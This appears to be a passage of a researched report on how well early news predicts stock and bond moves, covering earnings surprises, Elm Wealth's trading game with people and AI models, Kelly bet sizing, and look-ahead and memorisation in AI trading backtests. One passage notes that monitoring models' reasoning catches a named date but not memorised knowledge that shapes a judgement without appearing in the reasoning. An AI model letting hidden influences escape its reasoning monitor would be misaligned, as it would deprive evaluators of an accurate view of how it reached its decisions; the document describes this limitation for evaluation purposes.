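Predicting which stocks will gain the most in a day is harder than predicting whether a stock will rise or fall. On days with at least 20 announcements, the company with the largest positive surprise had the best return only 9% of the time. The ten companies with the largest positive surprises included, on average, three or four of the ten best performers.

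Still, a low R-squared does not rule out large profits. Someone who is right 56% of the time on 100 independent trades has about an 87% chance of being right on more than half. The average moves are also large. Wu and colleagues sorted companies into fifths by earnings surprise and again by how favourable the text of the press release was. Companies in the top fifth on both measures rose 4.58% on average, and those in the bottom fifth on both fell 5.06%. A trader with advance copies of many announcements could be wrong about a third of them or more and still make a good profit.

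### Why prices move against the headline

Johnson and Zhao's *Contrarian Share Price Reactions to Earnings Surprises* examines shares that fell after good earnings or rose after bad ones. Such moves occurred in every quarter from 1985 to 2005 and were only slightly less common after the most extreme surprises.

One cause is that the published consensus may differ from what traders expect. Suppose analysts forecast earnings of $1.00 a share, but business has improved since they last updated their forecasts and traders now expect $1.10. An announcement of $1.05 counts as a positive surprise in the data but disappoints traders. Johnson and Zhao found that contrary moves were linked to out-of-date forecasts and to price changes before the announcement, which fits this explanation. The consensus that Wu and colleagues used could include forecasts up to 90 days old.

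The problem is much smaller for economic figures. From 2002 to 2005, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank ran a market for betting on US economic releases until about half an hour before publication. Gürkaynak and colleagues measured surprises against those market prices and against the usual survey. The estimated price responses differed by only about 5% to 15%, which was within the margin of error. An out-of-date consensus therefore cannot account for most of the movement in interest rates that headline surprises don't explain.

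Another cause is that most releases contain several pieces of news. The jobs report gives the number of new jobs, the unemployment rate and average hourly pay. Gürkaynak and colleagues estimate that a surprise of +1 in jobs raises the five-year yield by 5.3 basis points, a surprise of +1 in unemployment lowers it by 1.7, and a surprise of −1 in pay lowers it by 2.0. Together, the three should raise the yield by only about 1.5 basis points. The report also has around 40 pages of other data, including revisions to earlier months. News outside the headline figures typically moved the five-year yield by about 5.5 basis points on these days, as much as a typical surprise in the jobs figure. Someone who had seen only the jobs figure could easily have bet the wrong way.

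Company announcements mix good and bad news in the same way. Share prices were more likely to move against the earnings news when revenue pointed in the opposite direction from earnings, or when analysts responded to good earnings by cutting their forecasts for later quarters. Analysts often make these cuts because of guidance, the company's own statement about what it expects to earn next. A share's value depends on many years of future profit, so weak guidance can easily outweigh one good quarter.

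Share prices can also fall when the economic news is plainly good. A simple textbook formula values a share at

price = dividend / (k − g)

where k is the yearly return investors require and g is the growth rate of the dividend. With a dividend of $4, a required return of 7% and growth of 3%, the share is worth $100. Suppose a strong jobs report raises expected growth to 3.1% but also convinces investors that the Federal Reserve will raise interest rates, so that they now require 7.2%. The share is then worth about $97.60.

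Which effect is larger depends on the state of the economy. When growth was fast, as in the late 1990s, stronger-than-expected data tended to lower share prices. In recessions, and while interest rates were near zero, such data tended to raise share prices, because few investors feared a rate rise. Studies that ignored this difference often found no link between economic surprises and share prices, since the positive and negative effects cancelled out. A trader with tomorrow's jobs figure therefore also needs to predict how the Federal Reserve will respond.

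### Knowing the whole release

Several of these problems come from knowing one number instead of the whole document. The traders who bought hacked press releases had the full text, and an AI agent could read 40 pages of tables in seconds. The hit rates above may therefore be a poor guide to how well a reader with the full document would predict the price move.

The best evidence for the objection comes from bonds. Gürkaynak and colleagues added to their regression a single unobserved factor representing all the news in a release apart from the headline figures. R-squared for interest rates rose from 0.30–0.40 to 0.73–0.98. To check that the factor captures news, they removed the jobs surprise from the data and estimated the factor again. On the days of the jobs report, the new factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the removed surprise. On days of Federal Reserve decisions, the factor's largest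 values matched well-known changes of message, such as the January 2004 statement that dropped a promise to keep rates unchanged for a "considerable period".

But the factor was estimated from the bond price moves themselves. The result is strong evidence that news in the releases caused most of the moves. It doesn't show that anyone could have predicted them by reading the documents beforehand. A reader would have to work out which of hundreds of figures investors would care about and what they had expected for each one, and most of those figures aren't covered by any survey.

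The factor is more informative about shares because it contains no share prices. Adding it raised R-squared for S&P 500 futures from 0.24 to 0.47, which implies a hit rate of 74%. Even someone who knew the headline figures and foresaw this part of the bond market's reaction would have been wrong about the direction of share prices roughly one time in four.

In Wu and colleagues' study of company earnings, adding the text of the press release raised R-squared only from 3.3% to 4.4%. Selecting only companies where the text and the earnings surprise pointed the same way seemed to help more. With this filter, the method found about five of the day's ten best performers, up from about three and a half. Part of that gain probably came from having fewer companies to choose from, since the filter removed almost half of them.

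This was a weak test of reading, though, because the researchers removed the tables and their language models, all designed before 2020, processed only about the first 400 words of each release. *The News in Earnings Announcement Disclosures* (Siano, 2025) found that a large language model's reading of press releases explained three times as much of the variation in returns as older ways of scoring text. Some of the information in the text is about the size of the price move, not its direction. *The Language of Earnings Announcements* (Meursault, 2019) found that wording explained 11% of the variation in how far shares moved, up or down. That could help a trader decide how much to bet, but not whether to bet on a rise or a fall.

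Koijen and Levy (2026) ran a stronger test in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*. They gave leading AI models full transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers present the results and answer analysts' questions, and asked them to predict the market's reaction. They ran the test live, so the models could not have seen the outcomes in training. According to Chicago Booth's *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves*, the test covered nearly 2,000 announcements in late 2025, and the earnings surprise alone had an R-squared of about 5%. Combining the surprise with a model's reading of the transcript raised the R-squared to between 11% and 16%.

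Koijen and Levy then let the models learn from their mistakes by writing a rulebook and revising it after each round of predictions. This raised R-squared to between 17% and 19% for Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. Many of the rules were about expectations. One was to predict a poor reaction when a company that had yet to make a profit reported fast sales growth but no reduction in its losses. Another training method produced instructions to assume that good results were already reflected in the price, because the model had kept overestimating how excited investors would be.

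| Price and window | What the forecaster knows | R-squared | Implied hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates, 20 minutes | Headline figures | 0.30–0.40 | 68–72% |
| Interest rates, 20 minutes | Headlines and a factor estimated from bond prices | 0.73–0.98 | 83–95% |
| S&P 500 futures, 20 minutes | Headline figures | 0.24 | 66% |
| S&P 500 futures, 20 minutes | Headlines and the same bond factor | 0.47 | 74% |
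| Single shares, one day, 2006–2023 | Earnings surprise | 0.033 | 56% |
| Single shares, one day, 2006–2023 | Surprise and press release text | 0.044 | 57% |
| Single shares, one day, late 2025 | Earnings surprise | About 0.05 | 57% |
| Single shares, one day, late 2025 | Surprise and trained AI reading of the call | 0.17–0.19 | 64% |

For shares, then, a good reader of the whole event gets the direction right about 64% of the time, compared with 57% for someone who knows only the surprise. Under the formula's assumptions, the average gain from betting on the predicted direction is proportional to r, which rises from about 0.22 to between 0.41 and 0.44, so reading the call would nearly double the average gain per trade.

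Better models may well raise these figures. Opus 4.5 is no longer among the strongest, and Koijen and Levy expect that a perfect reader could explain far more than the earnings surprise does. In July 2026 they opened the test to anyone who wanted to enter a model. But their models had the earnings call, which an early copy of the press release would not include. Most companies hold the call after publishing their results, and managers answer questions they may not have seen in advance. A trader who obtained the release the night before would know the earnings figure and the company's prepared text, but would have to guess what managers would say on the call.

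## Trading on tomorrow's newspaper: people, professionals and AI models

Regressions on past announcements show how well a trader could predict prices in principle. To see how people do in practice, the investment firm Elm Wealth let them place simulated trades in past markets after reading a newspaper front page from about 36 hours in the future. The firm was testing a conjecture by Nassim Taleb, a writer and former options trader, that an investor who got the news 24 hours early would go bust within a year. In 2026, it repeated the test with four AI models.

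### The experiment with people

Elm Wealth ran the first experiment in November 2023 with 118 young adults trained in finance, most of them graduate students at selective American universities. Each received $50 and had 45 minutes to play. They saw 15 front pages of the Wall Street Journal, one from each year from 2008 to 2022, on which Elm Wealth had blacked out any report of how share and bond prices moved. The pages were split evenly among days with a US jobs report, days with a Federal Reserve announcement, and other days. All the days came from the more volatile half of trading days.

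Wednesday's front page reports Tuesday's events, so a player who saw it could trade at Monday's closing price and close the position at Tuesday's. Players could bet on a rise or a fall in the S&P 500 and in 30-year US government bonds, with leverage of up to 50 times in each, or skip the day. Trading cost nothing. Players kept what they had at the end, up to $100.

The average player finished with $51.62, a gain of 3.2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from breaking even. About 45% of players lost money, 16% went bust and 20% reached the $100 maximum. The 3.2% excludes the debts of players who went bust, which were up to a quarter of the starting stake. Including those debts lowers the average return to zero.

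Across 2,067 trades, the players were right 51.5% of the time. They were right on 56.2% of bond trades but only 48.2% of share trades, which fits the earlier evidence that economic news predicts interest rates better than share prices. Yet they placed 40% more trades in shares than in bonds and used more leverage on shares, an average of 13 times compared with 10 for bonds.

The players also didn't bet more when they were more likely to be right. They had 30 trading opportunities, with two markets on each of 15 days. On eight of these, about two thirds of the bets were correct, but these bets were no larger than the others. Players used total leverage above 20 times on about 30% of the days they traded. On 17 occasions they used the maximum of 100 times, which Elm Wealth estimated carried almost a 50% chance of losing everything.

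Six visitors to a public version of the game replayed it until they had learned every price move. They then bet the maximum in the right direction each time and multiplied their money by 70,575, which shows how much knowing the moves would have been worth. The paid players, who had read the same front pages, gained almost nothing.

### Five professional traders

Elm Wealth also invited five senior traders, including the founder of one of the ten largest hedge funds of its kind and the head of trading at a large US bank. All five made money, finishing with an average of 2.3 times their starting wealth. Their hit rate was about 63%, again higher in bonds (71%) than in shares (56%). They placed no bet on about a third of the opportunities and bet heavily on others, presumably when they were confident.

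One trader finished with 5.6 times the starting wealth, which raised the average a lot. The other four averaged about 1.5 times. The professionals also played unsupervised, though Elm Wealth trusts that they played honestly.

Elm Wealth's own figures suggest that bet sizing explains only part of the gap between professionals and students, though Elm Wealth attributes the gap mostly to it. If the students had used constant leverage of 6 times in shares and 8 times in bonds, their average gain would have been 10%, far below the professionals' 130%. But only 4% of them would have lost more than half their stake, compared with 28% in the real game, and none would have gone bust. The professionals' remaining advantage came from better predictions and from knowing which predictions to trust.

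Some of that skill may be easy to copy. Elm Wealth tried a rule that bet against bonds when most of the news pointed to stronger growth, higher inflation or a less accommodating Federal Reserve, and bet on bonds when most of it pointed the other way. Together with a similar rule for shares and the same constant leverage, this turned $1 into $2.40. The rules were right 58% of the time on shares and 64% on bonds. But Elm Wealth proposed them after the experiment, so they may fit these 15 days better than others.

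### How much to bet with a real edge

In an earlier experiment, players had no news to interpret. Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 students and young finance professionals $25 to bet on a simulated coin, and told them that it came up heads 60% of the time. (Victor Haghani founded Elm Wealth.) Players could bet for half an hour and win up to $250, but 28% went bust and only 21% reached the maximum. Eighteen players bet everything on a single flip at some point. In the researchers' simulations, steadily betting between 10% and 20% of one's money on heads gave about a 95% chance of reaching $250.

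Because each bet multiplies the player's wealth, the Kelly criterion finds the fastest-growing stake by maximising the average logarithm of wealth, as the mathematician Edward Thorp, who first applied the rule to blackjack, explains in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack, Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (1997). If the player stakes a fraction f of their wealth on heads, the growth rate per flip is

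g = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

This is highest where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. Larger stakes raise the player's average wealth but lower the wealth of a typical player, as these results for 100 flips from a $25 start show:

| Share of wealth staked on each flip | Wealth if exactly 60 flips are heads | Average over all possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $113 | $181 |
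| 20% (Kelly) | $187 | $1,263 |
| 40% | $20 | About $55,000 |
| 50% | $0.84 | About $345,000 |

A player who stakes half their wealth on each flip will almost certainly lose nearly everything, despite having an edge. Average wealth is high only because a tiny number of very lucky players become enormously rich. An agent that sought only to maximise expected wealth would stake everything on every flip and go bust at the first tails.

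Share and bond prices can move by any amount, so the rule for them takes a slightly different form. For a daily return R, ln(1 + R) is roughly R − R²/2. Averaging over many days gives an approximation for compound growth:

growth per day ≈ mean return − variance/2

Suppose a trade without leverage has a mean return m and a standard deviation s. With leverage L, the mean is Lm and the variance is L²s², so growth is about Lm − L²s²/2. Growth is highest at L = m/s², where the standard deviation of the trader's returns, or volatility, is Ls = m/s, which is the Sharpe ratio. Under the Kelly criterion, a trader with a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.2 should therefore accept a daily volatility of 20%.

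Growth at the Kelly amount is half the square of the Sharpe ratio, or 2% a day in this example. A trader who uses half as much leverage gets three quarters of that growth, and one who uses twice as much gets none. With still more leverage, the trader's wealth will typically shrink even though every bet is favourable. So Taleb's conjecture can hold for a trader who reads the news well but bets more than about twice the Kelly amount.

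Most people dislike risk more than the Kelly criterion assumes. In 1969 the economist Robert Merton derived a more general rule:

volatility = Sharpe ratio / risk aversion

The Kelly criterion is the special case in which risk aversion equals 1. Elm Wealth estimates that a typical wealthy investor's risk aversion is between 2 and 4. At a Sharpe ratio of 0.2, such an investor would accept a daily volatility of only 5% to 10%.

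These rules show that the students bet too much on shares. A trader who is right 55% of the time has a daily Sharpe ratio of about 0.1 if gains and losses are the same size. Elm Wealth assumed daily standard deviations of 1.75% for shares and 1.25% for bonds. Dividing 0.1 by each gives the leverage of 6 times and 8 times mentioned above. By the same calculation, the students' hit rate in bonds justified leverage of about 10 times, which is what they used on average. They used leverage of 13 times in shares, although their hit rate there didn't justify betting.

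The rules can also be used to value advance news. Elm Wealth considers an investor who is right 60% of the time and has a risk aversion of 2. To this investor, each trade is worth the same as a guaranteed gain of 1%, and the 15 front pages offer about 24 worthwhile trades. The investor should therefore be willing to pay up to 21% of their wealth for the pages.

### When the trader misjudges the edge

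John Kelly, the Bell Labs researcher who devised the rule, also linked bet sizing to the quality of a trader's information. For a trader who bets by the rule at fair odds,

growth = distance from price to truth − distance from belief to truth

According to *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a trader's wealth grows only if the trader's probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's. Closer here means a smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

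When the 60% coin is priced at 50%, a trader who knows the true odds stakes 20% of their money on each flip, and their money grows by about 2% a flip. A trader who believes the probability is 70% stakes 40% and slowly loses money. Overestimating the edge twofold thus wipes out its value, just as overreacting twofold to a secret cancelled the improvement in the Brier score in the earlier example. A perfect tip would let the trader double their money on every flip.

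Staking by the Kelly criterion is therefore dangerous for AI agents whose forecasts are less reliable than they appear. When Gu and colleagues applied it to AI forecasts of prediction markets, many of the models lost all their money. Under the rule, every disagreement with the market price counted as a real edge, and one large loss could wipe out a model's funds. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, notes that, for this reason, most systems using the rule stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount.

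### Four AI models play the game

In June 2026 Elm Wealth reported results for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on the same 15 days. Each model received the text of the front pages and $1 million in play money, and played the game ten times. Elm Wealth told the models to play as a typical middle-aged, wealthy American investor who was risking all their financial wealth but had a pension to cover basic needs. The models could not look up market data.

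For the base versions, Elm Wealth used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the fast reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4. It then tried high-reasoning versions, which spend longer working through a problem: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a third test, it had the models read *The Missing Billionaires*, a book on bet sizing by Haghani and his colleague James White, before they played. For Grok, it used the standard model in this test too. These were the average results:

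| Model and version | Hit rate | Daily Sharpe ratio | Leverage, shares / bonds | Mean daily return | Daily volatility | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, base | 60.7% | 0.31 | 10.8 / 7.8 | 10.48% | 33.3% | $2.59m |
| Claude, high reasoning | 67.9% | 0.50 | 5.2 / 3.8 | 9.75% | 19.5% | $3.34m |
| Claude, after the book | 65.3% | 0.47 | 1.7 / 1.1 | 2.20% | 4.8% | $1.37m |
| ChatGPT, base | 54.3% | 0.21 | 6.9 / 5.6 | 3.90% | 19.4% | $1.47m |
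| ChatGPT, high reasoning | 62.6% | 0.34 | 6.1 / 5.3 | 9.15% | 27.0% | $2.76m |
| ChatGPT, after the book | 61.5% | 0.32 | 1.1 / 1.0 | 1.30% | 4.1% | $1.20m |
| Gemini, base | 42.3% | 0.02 | 11.7 / 11.2 | 1.00% | 38.5% | $0.49m |
| Gemini, high reasoning | 55.3% | 0.16 | 14.6 / 17.6 | 8.30% | 53.3% | $0.53m |
| Gemini, after the book | 57.9% | 0.22 | 3.3 / 3.7 | 2.15% | 9.9% | $1.30m |
| Grok, base | 48.8% | 0.12 | 11.9 / 11.3 | 4.46% | 34.8% | $0.97m |
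| Grok, after the book | 46.8% | 0.14 | 2.2 / 1.9 | 0.90% | 6.3% | $1.12m |

The high-reasoning versions of Claude and ChatGPT predicted the direction of prices about as well as the five professionals. Grok was right less than half the time, but its Sharpe ratio was positive because its gains were larger than its losses.

High-reasoning Gemini and Claude had similar mean daily returns, 8.3% and 9.75%, yet Gemini lost almost half its money and Claude more than tripled its own. The growth formula explains why:

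Gemini: 0.083 − 0.533²/2 ≈ −0.059

Claude: 0.0975 − 0.195²/2 ≈ +0.078

Gemini's wealth was shrinking by about 6% a day, and Claude's was growing by about 8%. Over 15 days, these rates would turn $1 million into roughly $0.41 million for Gemini and $3.2 million for Claude, which is fairly close to what happened.

With a Sharpe ratio of 0.16, even the Kelly criterion justified a volatility of only 16%, but Gemini took on more than three times that. If it had made the same predictions with bets about 30% as large, its wealth would have grown by about 1.2% a day, to around $1.2 million. After reading the book, Gemini cut its leverage by more than three quarters and finished with $1.3 million.

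Dividing each model's Sharpe ratio by its volatility gives the risk aversion that would have justified its bets. For the base versions of Claude and ChatGPT this is about 1, so both bet roughly the full Kelly amount. Elm Wealth considers this far too much for the investor it described, but it would suit someone who cared only about long-run growth and knew the Sharpe ratio in advance. The figure is about 0.3 for base Grok and 0.05 for base Gemini, and no sensible goal would justify bets that large. High-reasoning Claude, at 2.6, was within Elm Wealth's range of 2 to 4. After reading the book, Claude and ChatGPT were at about 10 and 8, and gave up most of their profits by betting cautiously.

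The book barely changed the hit rates. For these models, bet sizing was easier to improve than prediction, because a developer can add sizing instructions to the prompt or limit bet sizes in software.

### Knowing the rule and applying it

All four models already knew about the Kelly criterion and explained the right approach when Elm Wealth gave them the coin game. They did not apply it to shares and bonds, where nobody had told them the odds.

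Grady and colleagues found a similar gap when five leading models bet on a simulated 2023–24 season of English Premier League football. The models discussed Kelly staking in nearly every case, but in 7 of the 25 runs they wrote code for it and never used it to place a bet. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct formula and then accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on a single match. All five models lost money on average, with losses ranging from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5. Better bet sizing would only have reduced these losses, because the models' forecasts were less accurate than the bookmakers' odds.

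Letting AI models choose their stakes can itself make them more likely to go bankrupt. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) tested six models in a gambling game with either a fixed $10 bet or a bet they chose between $5 and $100. Every model went bankrupt more often when it could choose. After a single loss, the models increased the share of their remaining money that they bet by 58% on average. The larger bets allowed may explain part of the increase in bankruptcies.

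The prompt's description of the trader also affects how much a model bets. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 staked about 13.5% of its starting money per round when told to play a poor person, but 4.5% when told to play a middle-income one. Elm Wealth's prompt described only a wealthy investor, so its leverage figures might change considerably with another description.

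Elm Wealth also let visitors to its website play against the base models. Over about 200 sessions, Claude finished with more money than the human player 76% of the time, ChatGPT 63%, Grok 51% and Gemini 43%. The visitors were playing for fun and used average leverage of 30 times, so beating them is much easier than beating professionals. *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* (Hong, 2026) reported the 76% figure alongside news that Scalable Capital had connected its trading platform to AI assistants. The bank requires customers to approve each trade, which offers some protection against oversized bets if customers recognise them, though many of Elm Wealth's human players would not have.

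### Fifteen days of evidence

The AI results depend heavily on a single day, when shares fell 3.51% and bonds rose 2.74%. Claude had bet on both moves, with leverage of 19 times on shares and 14 times on bonds, and roughly doubled its money. Without that day, it would have finished with about $1.3 million instead of $2.6 million, and ChatGPT would have lost about 5% instead of gaining 47%. These estimates use the base models' average bets for each day, which Elm Wealth published and which closely reproduce the reported returns for both models.

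Playing ten times added little evidence, because the models made nearly the same bets each time. Base Claude changed the direction of its share bet between rounds on only two of the 15 days. Its hit rate therefore amounts to about 18 correct predictions out of 30, and someone guessing at random would do at least that well 18% of the time. High-reasoning Claude's hit rate amounts to about 20 out of 30, and a random guesser would do at least that well 5% of the time. Both percentages are too low, because share and bond moves on the same day are related.

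The Sharpe ratios are just as uncertain. Over 15 days, chance alone would typically produce a ratio of about 0.26 above or below zero. High-reasoning Claude's 0.50 is nearly twice that, but the others are too close to zero to show a reliable edge. The small number of days also limits the human results, because the students' more than 2,000 trades were all on the same 30 price moves.

The models may also have remembered some of those moves. All 15 days fell before their training cutoffs, and *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that an older OpenAI model could often date Wall Street Journal front pages from their headlines alone. Elm Wealth told the models to reason only from the news and general knowledge, and monitored the reasoning of all except Grok. The monitoring would catch a model that named the date, but not one whose memory influenced its judgement without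 appearing in its reasoning.

The models did not recall every price move. On the day shares rose 2.70%, base Claude bet on a fall with 11 times leverage. But memory could have helped indirectly. Several of the students said they would have found the front pages more useful if they had known what investors were worried about at the time. A model trained on later accounts of those years may have that context, even if it cannot recall how prices moved on a particular day.

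The front pages may have given everyone some information about the price moves, even with those moves blacked out. Elm Wealth points out that journalists often describe news in light of the market's reaction, and may call a mixed jobs report "weak" because bond prices rose after it. A trader who had only the official figures before publication would probably predict prices less well than a trader with the newspaper.

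Haghani, White and Jerry Bell also have an interest in the result. Advisor Perspectives (2026) identifies Haghani as Elm Wealth's founder and chief investment officer, White as its chief executive and Bell as a partner. The firm manages money, has long argued that investors neglect bet sizing, and tested the models with its own book. The formulas for growth and leverage do not depend on the firm's data, but its view of how much risk is too much depends on its assumptions about the investor.

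Real trading would also be harder. LeCompte, in *LLMs Facing Their Shortcomings as Stock and Bond Market Traders*, describes the test as artificial and free of trading costs, with few trials. The game ignored price moves during the day, when a broker might close a highly leveraged position before the trader's prediction came true. Shares never moved by more than 3.51% on any day in the sample, while the US market has moved by more than 9% on seven days since 2000. At base Claude's average leverage in shares, a 9% move in the wrong direction would have wiped out nearly all its money.

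## Backtests in which AI agents saw future information

A backtest runs a trading strategy on past data to see what it would have earned. It can accidentally give the strategy future information, much as Elm Wealth deliberately gave its players the next day's news. Researchers call this look-ahead, meaning that the strategy uses information that did not exist or was not yet public at the time of the decision. The test may show a headline too early, or the AI model may have learned in training how the period turned out. A backtest with look-ahead is a poor measure of skill, but it can show how much early information is worth and whether an agent uses it.

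Wang's benchmark, the source of the earlier example of mistimed headlines, covers both problems. It includes 56 large US companies and three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and 2026 up to 11 November. Six models from four AI companies traded these stocks in 91 runs. After every fifth market close, the agent read prices, indicators and recent headlines, then placed orders that were filled at the next morning's opening price. Wang ran each period in a named version and a blind one, which replaced company names with codes, removed dates and rescaled prices.

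### Headlines from after the closing bell

The US stock market closes at 4 p.m. Suppose a company reports strong earnings at 4:05 p.m. on Tuesday. A backtest that matches headlines to prices by date will pair the earnings headline with Tuesday's closing price, set five minutes before the report. A strategy that buys at that price and sells at Wednesday's close captures any overnight rise, although nobody who waited for the headline could have bought at Tuesday's close.

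The simple headline rule described earlier earned 32.0 basis points per trade with this error and lost 6.7 without it. Its profit came from headlines published after the close. On those 178 headlines, Wang found that the rule earned 103.0 basis points per trade when they were matched by date and lost 8.3 when it had to wait for the next opening price. If each of those headlines led to one trade, the rest of the date-matched trades lost about 15 basis points on average.

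The error gave the rule the same advantage as a trader who received each headline shortly before the close, between a few minutes and eight hours early. Trading with a lead of a few hours returned roughly 1.1% more per trade than buying the next morning, even though the rule used only whether the news was good or bad.

Other headlines in the benchmark show the same pattern. After bad earnings news, shares trailed the S&P 500 by 0.79% over the next day when Wang matched by date, but by only 0.08% when Wang measured from the first opening price after the headline. Wang also sorted headlines into 22 kinds, such as good guidance or bad legal news. Five kinds seemed to predict the next day's return when matched by date, but none did when Wang used the true times. About 39% of earnings headlines came out after the close, compared with 1% of headlines about analysts' ratings, so the error most inflates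 the results of strategies that trade on earnings.

It is less clear how quickly the lead loses its value. For ten heavily covered companies in 2026, Wang tracked prices after earnings and guidance news that came out while the market was closed. By the end of the next trading day, shares had moved 1.64% in the direction of the news, relative to the S&P 500, with only 0.68 points of that coming in the first hour. A trader who acted after that hour would have kept 0.85% after costs, though with 90 events this is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The data are as consistent with half the move still being available as with Wang's conclusion that nothing measurable was left.

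A much larger study suggests that language models make good use of headlines they see before prices react. *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) had GPT-4 label headlines about 4,123 US companies, all published after the model's training cutoff, as good, bad or neutral. GPT-4's labels for each day's headlines, taken together, correctly predicted the direction of the first price reaction on 93% of days for overnight news and 89% for news during trading hours. Traders could have profited from that first reaction only if they had the news before the headlines were published.

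These rates are much higher than the earlier 56% to 64% for single companies partly because they describe whole portfolios. A small edge on each company becomes a fairly reliable one across many, as in the earlier example of 100 independent trades.

### Early headlines and late orders

Wang also gave the evening headlines to AI agents. In 18 runs, agents powered by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash saw every headline published before midnight, although they were supposed to be deciding at the 4 p.m. close. Their orders still went through at the next morning's price. The table shows the average five-day return, relative to the S&P 500, on decisions about companies with news that evening:

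| Headlines the agent saw | Measured from the close before the news | Measured from the next morning's price |
|---|---|---|
| Published before the close | +0.06% | −0.15% |
| Published up to midnight | +0.53% | 0.00% |

The right-hand column shows what the agents could earn. Seeing headlines early did not measurably increase those earnings, because the agents' orders went through only after other traders had read the news too.

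Even measured from the earlier price, the gain of 0.53% is within the margin of error. The simple rule seems to have made better use of the early headlines than the agents, although the rule and the agents held shares for different periods. One likely reason is that the rule traded on every headline that met its criteria, while the agents cited news for fewer than a third of their decisions. Agents with the evening headlines also took more risk, and their largest fall from a peak was 2 percentage points deeper on average.

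Even a deliberate search can miss mistakes like this. Wang's software checks for look-ahead by replacing all prices and headlines after a chosen date with random ones, then rebuilding what the agent would have seen up to that date. If the rebuilt version differs from the original, future information has leaked in. Wang tested the check by planting four kinds of leak. It missed three of the four kinds in every 2026 run, because those leaks lasted only a day and the agent didn't trade on any of the chosen dates. Once Wang moved the dates to days when the agent traded, the check caught all 48 planted leaks.

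### Outcomes remembered from training

Correct timestamps do not keep future information out of a backtest if the model's training data covers the outcome. ThinkAdvisor (2026) points out that a model tested on March 2020 has already been trained on data showing how that month turned out. The problem affects any backtest on years before the training cutoff. For example, PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026) reports that eight of JPMorgan's agents beat both a standard mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds and the bank's own rules-based model. Unless the test rules out memory, that result could come from either memory or skill.

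Wang tested GPT-5.6 Luna's memory directly by asking it, without giving it any data, how particular shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. (A rank correlation is 1 if the answers put the moves in the right order and 0 if there is no relationship.) It named the right direction 75% of the time, against 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The earlier formula linking correlation to hit rate gives 74%. For moves after the training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

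This was better information about share prices than an early copy of an earnings report, since knowing the earnings surprise alone gave a hit rate of about 57%. Recall of the 2022 moves varied widely between models, from a correlation of 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to only 0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta.

Yet GPT-5.6 Luna did not trade profitably on what it remembered. Wang asked it to forecast the next 20 days from the same market data with and without the company names. The names should have improved the forecasts if the model was drawing on its memory, but they made the forecasts slightly worse. The model could recall the moves when asked about them, but did not use them when forecasting from data. Similarly, models could explain the Kelly criterion but failed to apply it when sizing bets.

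In the trading runs, real names mainly led agents to hold more shares. The named run was more exposed to the market in 38 of 43 pairs of named and blind runs, and its return was 1.3 percentage points higher on average across all pairs. Wang found no sign that names improved the choice of shares. The experiments do not show why the agents do not use the memory, and Wang warns that an agent asked a different question might use it.

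A companion study, *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026), found one that did. It tested agents on 598 earnings announcements by the same companies. The agent decided two trading days before the share price would react, bought or sold at the next opening price, and closed the position at the end of the reaction day. It could read recent headlines, price history, the results of similar companies and data on short selling (bets that a share will fall), but none of these revealed the coming result.

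Wang then removed all of that material and gave GPT-5.6 Luna only the company's ticker symbol and the dates. It correctly predicted whether the share price would outperform or underperform the market for 59.2% of announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% of those after it. Trading on its answers earned 18.5 basis points per announcement before the cutoff. After the cutoff, it declined to trade on any of the 137 announcements.

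The 59.2% is very unlikely to be luck, and a habit of predicting rises would not explain it, since shares beat the market in only 52% of cases. The fall to 53.3% is weaker evidence because, with 137 announcements after the cutoff, a change at least that large in either direction would happen by chance about one time in five.

Over the whole sample, the model was right 57.9% of the time when given nothing to read, while no agent that read the headlines and other data did better than 54.5%. The extra information seems to have distracted the agents from something more useful, much as knowing team names made basketball fans worse at predicting winners.

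Results from Gemini 3.5 Flash are clearer evidence that memory can produce trading profits. On announcements before the model's cutoff, a multi-step reasoning agent using it earned 32.6 basis points per announcement when it knew the company's name and 1.4 when it did not. After the cutoff, the agent lost 25.5 basis points per announcement when it knew the name, a worse result than when it did not. Comparing runs with and without the name matters because the periods differed. Buying before every announcement earned 71.2 basis points in 2020 and lost 32.6 in 2026, so any agent that mostly bought would have looked better on the older data.

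Memory also improved agents' warnings of further falls. In 409 cases where a share had fallen at least 3% on bad news, the companion study asked agents how likely a further fall of 10% was within 20 trading days. In pairs of 2020 cases where one share did fall further and the other did not, a Gemini agent that knew the names gave the first a higher probability 73% of the time, compared with 57% when it did not know them. Someone testing the agent on the 2020 crash with real names could easily have mistaken its memory for skill at predicting further falls.

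Hiding the names reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a model might still recognise a famous crash from the price pattern. The safest test uses events after every model's training cutoff, but there are few of these. Wang had 75 announcements from July 2026 onwards, and no agent reliably made money on them.

### Trading on public news alone

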